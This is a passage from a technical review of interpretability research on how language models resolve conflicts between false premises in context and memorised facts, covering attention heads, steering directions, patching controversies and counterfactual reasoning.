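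### A false sentence and a false passage

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, varied how much text supports the false claim. Their dataset, which later papers call ParaConflict, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Each fact comes in three forms. For the capital of France, the first has no premise ("The name of the capital city of France is"), the second begins by stating that the capital is Beijing, and the third asks a question after a paragraph that praises Beijing as the heart of France. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model named the true capital 94% of the time with no premise, 15% after the false sentence and 1% after the paragraph.

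They switched off individual heads in Gemma and measured how the probability of the supplied answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most after a single false sentence.

| Head switched off | Change after one false sentence | Change after a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

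When one sentence states the false claim, all four heads suppress the supplied answer, so they act as memory heads in the sense used here (the paper labels them context heads). When a passage makes the same claim, heads 9.3 and 13.5 support the supplied answer. The same head can therefore be a memory head for one prompt and a context head for another.

Li's team saw a similar reversal when they removed the attention step or the MLP from whole layers. Nearly every removal made the true answer less likely with no premise and more likely after a passage. This is weaker evidence, because the true answer starts out almost certain with no premise and almost impossible after a passage, so almost any damage to the model would produce the same reversal.

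Combining interventions did not work reliably either. After a false passage, the true answer had an average probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although switching off each of the ten alone had helped.

### How one head can do both jobs

Li and colleagues explain these results with a transformer that has two layers, with one head per layer, and learns two tasks. In factual recall, the text contains a subject, such as "Poland", and ends with a trigger word, and the model must produce the answer it has memorised for that subject. In the copying task, the trigger word appears twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time.

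A single head in the second layer can both copy an answer from the prompt and recall a memorised one. The first-layer head marks each position with the word that came before it. At the final trigger word, the second-layer head gives a score of $C_1$ to any position whose previous word was the trigger, and $C_2$ to any subject. From a position that followed the trigger, it copies the word there with strength $C_3$, and from a subject it writes the memorised answer with strength $C_4$. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces such a head in a simplified version where the first layer has already learned to mark previous words.

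Now suppose the text contains both the trigger followed by "London" and, elsewhere, "Poland". The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so the two answers receive

$$\text{logit(London)} = \frac{C_3\, e^{C_1}}{Z}, \qquad \text{logit(Warsaw)} = \frac{C_4\, e^{C_2}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the weights add up to 1. The model answers "Warsaw" if $C_4 e^{C_2}$ is greater than $C_3 e^{C_1}$. Neither task was ambiguous during training, and the conflict appears only when one text calls for both. A fact that is common in the training data would plausibly have a larger $C_4$, which fits Yu's finding that models remember the capitals of often-mentioned countries more reliably.

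As an invented example, let $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 10$, and ignore all other words. The second head puts 73% of its attention on "London" and 27% on "Poland", so the logits are 7.3 for "London" and 2.7 for "Warsaw". If we delete the first head, nothing marks "London" as following the trigger, and the attention score of "London" drops to 0. The second head then puts 27% of its attention on "London" and 73% on "Poland", so the logits swap and "Warsaw" becomes the higher one, although the second head's weights are unchanged.

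Deleting only the second head also helps, because it removes the lead of "London" and leaves both logits at 0. Deleting both heads also leaves both logits at 0, which is worse for "Warsaw" than deleting only the first. So two interventions that each help can work less well together than one of them does alone. This example doesn't show that Gemma's head 9.3 works this way, since a real model has many more layers and heads.

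### Running the model twice

In the example, removing the first head changes the second head's behaviour. Li's team avoid this problem by running the model twice, in a method they call JuICE (Just Run Twice).

To choose the heads in the first stage, the researchers take four facts about capitals, each in all three forms, and scale each head up and down in turn. A head's score is the total change in the probability of the desired answer. They discard any head with a negative score on any form, then add up each remaining head's scores and keep the five heads with the highest totals (ten in larger models). They do this separately for heads that help when strengthened and heads that help when weakened.

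In the second stage, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the output $\hat o_j$ of each chosen head $j$. They then run the same prompt again and replace the head's new output $o_j$ with

$$\tilde o_j = o_j + \beta\, \hat o_j,$$

where $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. They set its size on separate validation data. A single-run version would use $o_j + \beta o_j$, which scales whatever the head happens to do after the earlier changes.

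In the invented example with $\beta = -1$ for both heads, the first head's output cancels exactly. The second head now produces 2.7 for "London" and 7.3 for "Warsaw". Subtracting the saved values of 7.3 and 2.7 leaves −4.6 for "London" and +4.6 for "Warsaw", so the model answers "Warsaw". The single-run version would again have left both words at 0.

The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over the six subjects. All the methods that change heads selected them using capitals alone.

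| Model and method | No premise | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to rely on memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Jin's head removal | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Instruction to rely on memory | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
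| Jin's head removal | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Single run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Two runs | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The last column matters most for understanding what a premise does inside a model. Llama 3 almost never gave the true answer after a convincing false passage. With at most 20 of its heads adjusted, it gave the true answer about as often as it did without a premise. The passage had evidently not erased the stored fact or made it unreachable.

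The method also works when the prompt's answer is the desired one. On five datasets of this kind, with tasks such as completing "Better late than" with "early" as instructed, it raised Llama 3's average accuracy from 43.4% to 66.8%. It is less reliable on some other models and prompts. With Phi-2, a Microsoft model, only 50.2% of answers were true after a false passage, compared with 62.4% with no premise. When the researchers reworded the prompts at random, Llama 3's result after a false sentence fell from 84.2% to 70.8%. They also selected the heads using the same three forms as the test, so the heads' consistency across those forms may not extend to others.

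### Words that gain probability just by appearing

An answer that matches the premise may not even depend on what the premise claims. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any word in the context becomes more likely as the next word, and call this contextual entrainment. For a token $t$, they compare its logit with and without the context:

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context, question}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{question}).$$

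If the prompt is "Promotion What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", then $\Delta_t$ is positive for the randomly chosen word "Promotion". The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context can multiply that by 10 to 100.

False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. "On the inside, bananas are green" raised "green" as an answer about mangoes by more than the true sentence about bananas raised "white". The false sentence makes no claim about mangoes, so this isn't a knowledge conflict, and even a model that accepted the sentence would have no reason to call mangoes green.

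This affects how we should read all the experiments in which "London" becomes more likely after "The capital of Poland is London". Part of the increase may come from the word "London" appearing in the prompt. A fairer test would use a baseline prompt that mentions London without making the claim, such as "London is rainy", and count only the increase beyond that baseline as evidence about the premise. Even that increase could come from matching the sentence's pattern.

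The size of this correction depends on the model. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. After a false claim such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the logit of "Munich" rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. For a random word, the increase was 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. The false claim therefore had about twelve times the effect of a random word in the smallest model and nearly the same effect in the largest. The comparison is rough because "Munich" is already a more plausible answer than a random word. Larger models seem better at discounting false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

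Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of effect for whole sentences in 26 models. The effect can lower accuracy even when the added sentence is true. The base version of Gemma 2 9B answered 57.0% of questions correctly with no added sentence. After a false sentence about the same subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France", it answered 29.3% correctly. After a true sentence about something else, such as "Paris is part of France", it answered 7.6% correctly. The other two base models they tested did worse after the false sentence than after the true one. So wrong answers after a premise are not enough to show that a model has accepted it.

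Much of this effect also depends on attention heads. Niu and colleagues trained a switch for each head in Llama 3.1 8B to find a small set whose removal cancels the effect. For questions about capitals, the set contained 36 of the 1,024 heads. With the context present, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among possible next words, and removing the heads pushed it down to about 1,290th. The sets differed between subjects, which is their main objection to Jin's division of heads into universal memory heads and context heads. But Liu and Chu found that 2% to 4% of heads recur across at least half of their subjects. Removing only those heads cut the average effect roughly in half, while removing each subject's own set nearly eliminated it, so some of the heads are evidently general and others are specific to a subject.

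### What tips a model towards context or memory

Fouilhé and colleagues compared how several factors affect whether a model gives the supplied answer or the remembered one, testing up to 31 models. The table gives the main effects in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Effect | Same direction in every model tested? |
|---|---|---|
| False passage instead of one false sentence | Supplied answers up by 1 to 57, median 19 | Yes |
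| Stating the false claim twice | Supplied answers reach 85–97% | Yes, but only Pythia tested |
| Larger model | Rank correlation with remembered answers of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the subject | No, some families reverse on some subjects |
| Training after pretraining | Remembered answers down 12.7 in Qwen3, up 20.9 in Ministral Instruct | No |
| Wording of the question | Remembered answers differ by 7 to 95 between the best and worst wording | No |
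| Unrelated paragraph before the question | Supplied answers up by as much as 64 or down by as much as 39 | No |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, cut Qwen3-8B's remembered answers about book authors by 59.8 points but raised them by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. The position of the claim also matters. The paragraph about plant cells raised Pythia-2.8B's supplied answers to 93% when it stood between the false claim and the question, but the figure was only 40.7% when the paragraph came first and the claim stood right before the question. Simple copying doesn't easily explain this difference, because it should work best when the claim is recent.

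With effects this large, a single prompt format can't establish that a model "trusts its context".

### Before and after instruction tuning

Most of the original head studies used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rewired or Gated?* whether instruction tuning makes a new set of heads handle the conflict (rewiring) or changes the strength of the old ones (gating). They compared base and tuned versions of three small models on ParaConflict prompts with one-token answers. The table shows how often each version followed the false claim.

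| Model | False sentence, base | False sentence, tuned | False passage, base | False passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare false sentence but hardly affected their response to a passage. Tuned models also gave neither answer more often, so not all of the drop comes from models answering from memory. Fouilhé's results for Qwen3 were the opposite, so resistance to bare claims is not a general result of post-training.

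Pandere's team ranked the heads by how strongly a small change in each one's output moved the model between the two answers. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both top-ten lists divided by the number in at least one, so nine matches out of ten give 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap was 0.67 to 0.82 for false sentences and 0.67 to 1.00 for passages, far above what two random lists would give. Only two or three heads per model switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other.

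They also suppressed the five strongest context heads, which lowered the share of supplied answers by 83 points in the base Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by at most 3 points on average. The drops were smaller in the tuned models, partly because those models followed the premise less to begin with.

The evidence for gating is good for the heads but weaker for the connections between them. In Qwen, the 50 most important connections overlapped by only 0.39, which counts as neither preserved nor rewired under the paper's rule. Qwen's top-20 heads for false sentences also overlapped by only 0.54, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set for a preserved circuit. Questions about athletes made up 61% to 70% of the prompts, and the tuned models were given plain text without the chat formatting used in practice.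 *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that makes models rely more on supplied text.

These results are compatible with the role changes Li's team found, because Pandere's team changed the model's training while keeping the prompt fixed, and Li's team changed only the prompt. The same heads may remain important after tuning, although what each contributes still depends on the prompt.

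### What holds beyond one template

The most stable finding is that the conflict occurs in the later layers. In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues studied, the logit lens clearly separates the two answers only in the second half of the network. In Pandere and colleagues' models, 81% to 100% of the important heads shared by the base and tuned versions are in the upper half. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images. The heads that favour the picture's answer over the remembered one, and those that do the reverse, are concentrated in its final layers.

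The finding that changing a few heads can change the answer also holds up. Heads chosen on one subject can work on another, but how well they work depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the falsehood. When Li's team used Jin's method with heads chosen on capitals, Llama 2 7B's rate of true answers about company headquarters rose from 1.1% to 74.0% after a false sentence, but only from 0.7% to 12.1% after a false passage. In Gemma, the rate reached only 22.4% after the false sentence.

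Labels that assign a head one fixed role were the least reliable. A head that favours the remembered answer when the context is one sentence may favour the answer given in the context when the context is a paragraph long. The GPT-2 heads that seemed to preserve true facts also suppress true words. Before calling a head a context head, researchers need to specify the prompts and test the head on several forms of the same claim.

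## Instructions to follow or ignore the context

The prompts that Yu's, Jin's and Ortu's teams used to find context heads and memory heads mostly don't specify which answer is right. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an instruction that does, which they call the intent. In their simplest example, the prompt states that the capital of France is London, adds either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and asks for the capital of France. The right answer is Paris after the first instruction and London after the second.

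In the training data, the false claim comes in a paragraph that a language model wrote. One paragraph describes the Finnish-born artist Pasi Rautiainen, who moved to Tunisia and received honorary citizenship from its government. The model then has to complete "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of", with Tunisia if it should follow the paragraph and presumably with Finland if it should not. (Because the paragraph calls him Finnish-born, a model could get "Finland" by reading as well as by remembering.)

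Minder and colleagues measured pair accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly both when told to follow the context and when told to ignore it. A model that always follows the context scores 0, although half of its answers are right. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B reached roughly 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 items or with ten worked examples in the prompt. It did much worse on arithmetic where the context redefines part of the expression, such as "5 = 9" before (5 + 1)/2.

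### Narrowing down the layers

To follow an instruction to use or ignore the context, a model has to retrieve both the remembered answer and the answer in the context, and choose between them. To find where the model chooses, the researchers took two prompts that differ only in the instruction. They patched the outputs of some layers' attention steps at the last token from one run into the other and checked whether the answer switched. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion sets of layers to try.

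Their search avoids this by adding layers one at a time. It copies the attention output of the first layer, then of the first two, and so on, until the other run's answer has a probability of at least 0.88 at some layer. (The researchers read probabilities at middle layers with Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself translates an activation into words.) The search then drops layers from the beginning as long as the probability stays that high. If later layers lower the answer's probability again, it copies their attention output too, until the answer leads by 0.3 at the output.

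Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. When the researchers copied them from a run with the "listen" instruction, the context's answer still had a low probability until after layer 24. So these layers seem to carry the instruction, and later layers retrieve the answer that fits it. The two steps are less separate for remembered answers, which arrive mainly through attention in layers 13 to 18, overlapping with the layers that carry the instruction.

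### One direction in layer 16

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that carries the intent. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1, and let $P = uu^\top$ be the projection onto its line. Let $h_t$ be the stream at the last token of the prompt they want to change, and $h_s$ the stream for the same prompt with the opposite instruction. The patch is

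$$\tilde h_t = (I-P)\,h_t + P\,h_s = h_t + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_t)\,u.$$

The patch replaces the component along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds $u$ by freezing the model and training $u$ to make the opposite prompt's answer as probable as possible after the patch.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, let $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the "ignore" prompt gives (−2, −6) and the "listen" prompt gives (6, 3), so their components along $u$ are −6 and 6. Patching the "ignore" run adds 12$u$, which gives (5.2, 3.6). The component along $u$ is now 6, as in the "listen" run. The component at right angles to $u$ is still 2, although it is 3 in the "listen" run.

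With $u$ in hand, the researchers no longer needed a second prompt. They deleted the instruction and set the component to a fixed value $c$,

$$\tilde h = (I-P)\,h + c\,u,$$

with $c = 6$ for the context and $c = -6$ for memory. The fine-tuned model then had a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it read a written instruction. The same direction also worked on the instruct model without fine-tuning, which scored 73%, well above its result with the written instruction. In the base model with ten worked examples, steering did better than the written instruction and better than steering the fine-tuned model. Without examples the base model scored 0%, which Minder's team attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.

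They also measured the component along $u$ in unpatched runs with the instruction in the prompt. The gap between its average values under the two instructions correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908 across versions of Llama. The same procedure found a working direction in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with correlations above 0.87.

### Effects that a patch creates

Patching along a direction can change a model's answer even if the unpatched model doesn't use that direction to produce the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. Without a patch, the output is always $x$ and comes from the third entry. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it if it weren't always 0.

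The inputs 1 and 5 give activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the stored input would give the same output, but the patch doesn't change the third entry. Instead, it takes the difference between the inputs in the first entry, which doesn't affect the output, and adds part of that difference to the second entry, which does.

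Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which Mary and John go to the store. Replacing the layer 8 MLP activation along only a trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output step ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%.

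Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such effects as facts about how networks represent things. They point out that the GPT-2 patch changed at most 4.2% of the predictions. They also argue that even the third entry of the tiny network fails the removal test, since removing its inert part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. But they didn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect for both the third entry and the misleading direction, so this network is too simple to settle the dispute.

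Minder and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but some of their results bear on it. They patched the residual stream, which Makelov's team consider safer than an MLP because everything that earlier layers add at a position passes through it. The best evidence is an early experiment in Minder's appendix, where copying the entire residual stream after layer 16 also switched the answer. In Makelov's GPT-2 case, copying the whole activation did not have the trained direction's effect.

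The other controls are weaker. Steering without an instruction, and on models that never saw the task, shows that the direction can control the answer, but a misleading direction might do so too. A misleading direction would also have different values under the two instructions in unpatched runs, because of its inert part. The correlation with pair accuracy is harder to explain with a misleading direction, though models that understand the instruction better may represent it more strongly everywhere.

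The size of the effect is a separate problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), directions trained with the same kind of objective often changed the output more than copying the whole state did. The effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up roughly to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, as when +8 and −3 make 5. An objective that rewards a larger effect favors such parts. Trained directions also had an effect at 4,300 of the 4,630 sites where copying the whole state had no significant one, although most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the two effects side by side. Minder's team report answer probabilities for copying the whole stream but pair accuracy for the direction, so it is unclear how much of the 83% reflects what the model normally does at layer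 16.

### Training a model to follow the context

If models already have a direction for relying on the context, training them to rely on it might strengthen that direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tested this in September 2026 by training nine versions of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Five used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards good answers. Three used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and one used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

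The main test used 1,089 facts that the starting model knew and paired each with a false statement in the prompt. Counting only answers that matched either the false statement or the remembered fact, the starting model followed the false statement 55.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this rate by 0.4 to 3.6 points, supervised training on conflicts by 6.2, and DPO by 8.7. On the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. These results don't show which method has the largest effect in general, because the training data also differed, and four of the five reinforcement learning versions trained on questions without any conflict.

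Before any training, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 21, pointing from items the starting model had answered from memory towards items where it had followed the context. They later added this direction to the starting model or subtracted it from trained models, and compared the effects with those of random vectors of the same length. The table gives the share of known items on which the model gave only the supplied answer.

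| Model and change | With the direction | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| Supervised on conflicts, subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| DPO, subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |

Adding the direction recovered 35% of DPO's gain on the same 137 items at the largest strength that passed the side-effect checks, and 40% at a higher strength. The model's own version of the direction hardly rotated during DPO training, and its cosine with the original was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint. The researchers switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn. In every trained version they tested this way, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as in the starting model. None of these heads were among the most important for a matched fact-recall task.

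Adding the direction gives good evidence about where the gains come from, but it leaves 60% to 65% of DPO's gain unexplained. Subtracting it is less informative. It lowered the supervised model to 26.7%, far below the 46.7% that the starting model scored without modification, so it removed more than training had added. This would happen if all versions of the model used the direction, even if training had worked in some other way. Subtraction also made the DPO model fail to give a clear answer more often (41% of items, against 27% with a random vector).

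### More than one direction

The audit supports Minder's claim that a mechanism for choosing between context and memory exists before task-specific training, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is a single direction. The researchers estimated a second direction, based on whether a context was present, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first (cosine 0.146). When they removed one direction and added or subtracted the other, the effect survived in three of four tests. Nobody has compared either direction with Minder's, which came from explicit instructions and different models.

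The audit's main direction may also partly reflect the model's confidence in its memory. The direction predicted which answers DPO would change with an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.718 for the difference in probability between the two answers.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one dimension is too few, because a line running from "memory" to "context" can't represent cases where both support the same answer or each supplies half of it. They trained two perpendicular directions, one for each source, in the same three model families. When the sources conflicted, the models aligned more with the context direction as they neared the final answer, but they aligned more with the memory direction when the sources agreed.

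However, Islam and colleagues divide each direction's score by the sum of the two, so the result is again a position on a single line. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.1. Their criticism also goes beyond what Minder's team tested, because every item in the Minder study forces a choice.

The direction has limits even as a way to control a model. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports a rerun of Minder's procedure to see whether steering towards the context would stop a model from giving the answer its prior favours. Steering had minimal effect, and changing its strength only lowered accuracy.

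### Choosing a source

Minder's direction $u$ most plausibly represents which source the answer should come from. "The capital of France is London" is false whether the prompt says "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". If $u$ represented whether the premise is true, the component along it would be the same in both prompts, but it changes. A model could represent the claim as false throughout and still answer "London" because the user asked for the answer given in the text.

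All the passages are false, so the data can't distinguish following the context from answering as if a falsehood were true. Adding true passages would help, because if the direction represents a choice of source, its value after "Only listen to the context" should be the same whether the passage names London or Paris. A truth probe would also help, as it would for the context heads. On the same assumption, the probe should still score the premise as false when $c$ is set to 6 and the model answers "London". Minder's team also leave open whether the direction affects instruction-following in general.

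Steering towards the context worked best when the model could copy the answer. If the context states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model only has to repeat the 7. If it states that 5 + 1 = 8, the answer to (5 + 1)/2 is 4, which appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to combine the false premise with ordinary division.

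## Reasoning from a false premise with the rest of the world unchanged

Hypothetical questions often require a model to combine a false premise with what it already knows. Given "If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, what language would people around it speak?", the right answer is Italian. Getting there takes two steps:

$$\text{Eiffel Tower} \xrightarrow[\text{from the premise}]{\text{is in}} \text{Rome} \xrightarrow[\text{from stored knowledge}]{\text{people speak}} \text{Italian}$$

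To reason from the premise that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model has to drop the stored fact that the tower is in Paris but still use the stored fact about what Romans speak. It also has to move the tower rather than rename Paris "Rome", which would make the premise true too but leave the people around the tower speaking French. Readers move the tower because that changes less, much as Lewis's account of fiction suggests.

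The premise can also supply the second step, or neither. The last two questions in this table come from Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*

| Question | First step | Second step | Right answer | Repeating the premise | Ignoring the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, what language would people around it speak? | Rome (premise) | Italian (memory) | Italian | Rome | French |
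| If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Paris (memory) | Italy (premise) | Italy | Italy | France |
| If New York were located in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Paris (memory) | France (memory) | France | Canada | France |

Neither shortcut gets all three questions right, so the model has to work out whether the premise matters for each one. For the second question, it can do so only after the first step, because the question doesn't mention Paris.

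Models have trouble combining two facts from memory even when both are true. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without letting them write out their reasoning. The models answered at least 94% of questions correctly when the prompt supplied a chain of up to three facts about invented names. When they had to recall two facts from memory, they got only 37% to 64% right, although they knew each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that suggests a possible reason. A model often retrieves the item that links the two facts, but its later layers then fail to use it. So when a model answers a hypothetical wrongly, the false premise may not be the cause.

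Combining stored knowledge with a fact in the text need not be the difficulty either. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) reports that the two combine well in either order. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether a changed fact carries over to the facts that depend on it, and found that stating the change in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. That prompt begins "Imagine that", according to *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), so it is an explicit hypothetical.

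### Vegetarian cats

In an early test of hypotheticals, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023, *Counterfactual reasoning*) gave five older models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. The premise makes the cats vegetarians, but what vegetarians eat has to come from the model's stored knowledge. The table shows how often each model preferred the word that fits the hypothetical, over 10,720 generated items.

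| Model | No first sentence | "Because cats are carnivores" | "If cats were vegetarians" | The same, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |

The hypothetical moved every model except BERT towards "cabbages", but the last column shows that most of them were not reasoning about a hypothetical world. In that column, the second sentence reads "In reality, families feed cats with", so the right word is "fish" again. Only GPT-3 changed its preference much. The others mostly continued to favour "cabbages" because "vegetarians" was nearby, much as any word in a prompt can raise the probability of an answer. GPT-3 succeeded only partly, since its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% on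 the smaller set of items from a psychology experiment.

A further test replaced cats with "the pets" so that GPT-3 could not rely on stored knowledge about cats. After "If the pets were vegetarians", a reader infers that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of these items, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians" and 73.8% with no first sentence. It therefore distinguished "if" from "because", but the word "vegetarians" still made it more likely to prefer "cabbages".

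All five models tended to prefer the hypothetical answer more strongly after the premise when they had preferred the real-world answer more strongly without any context. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because models have seen more text about well-known facts, including more hypotheticals.

### Premises that add, contradict or don't matter

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder first tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) on yes/no questions about causes, where guessing scores 50%. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 such examples with written reasoning.

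| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
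| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | High, near 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

The result fits the researchers' description of responses "oscillating between stored and contextual facts" better than the claim in the paper's abstract that models often resort to using only their stored knowledge. If the premise reverses the right answer in every contradicting question, a model that always ignored the premise would score about 0%, not 50%.

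Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers. Under the standard prompt, which ended with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context," models had to judge whether one event "logically" causes another. This wording doesn't clearly restrict them to the hypothetical. In the cactus example, the premise adds a new effect of heavy rain but doesn't remove the old ones, such as rotting the roots of cacti, so "no" is defensible. The question about the Eiffel Tower in Rome is less ambiguous, because a tower has only one location and the premise replaces it.

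### What fine-tuning taught a small transformer

To exclude the effects of training that rewards factual answers, Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world. Its facts are triples such as $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$, meaning that entity $e_1$ has relation $r_1$ to entity $e_2$. That fact and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$ together imply that following $r_1$ and then $r_2$ from $e_1$ leads to $e_3$. They trained each transformer on all the single facts and some of the two-step inferences, until it could also make the inferences they had held back.

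They then fine-tuned it to answer two-step questions preceded by one false triple. The triple replaced the first step in a third of the questions, replaced the second step in another third, and was irrelevant to the rest. The first entity in every training question came from the same 20% of the entities.

The transformer soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This is always right when the premise alters the second step, so accuracy on those questions rose quickly. It is wrong on the other two kinds of question, so a model that did only this would get about a third of a balanced test right. With further training, accuracy fell on one of the two kinds of question where the premise matters, though the paper is inconsistent about which. The transformer never did well when the premise was irrelevant, so it had learned to use a premise without learning when to ignore one.

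Fine-tuning in general did not cause the failure, since the model quickly reached 100% when the researchers instead fine-tuned it to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary two-step questions. They conclude that training on false premises damages stored knowledge. But a model that copies the premise will fail the irrelevant questions even if all its stored facts are intact. The experiments that adjusted attention heads showed that a fact can be missing from a model's answers and still be recoverable. Asking the model trained on false premises the same questions without any premise would show whether it had lost the facts or was just not using them.

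Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers mixed the false-premise questions into the original training. On the worst of the three kinds of question it approached 100%, and it did so faster when a special marker preceded each false-premise question. So a transformer can learn to override facts selectively, at least in a small invented world, though the researchers warn that this training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary facts.

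The large models GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worst when the premise contradicted their knowledge, while the small fine-tuned transformer made the opposite error and relied on the premise too much. Yamin's team attribute the difference to factuality training in commercial models, which is plausible but untested. When they fine-tuned larger models, accuracy with irrelevant premises rose for GPT-4o but fell for Llama 3.1 8B.

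### Supposing something and then undoing it

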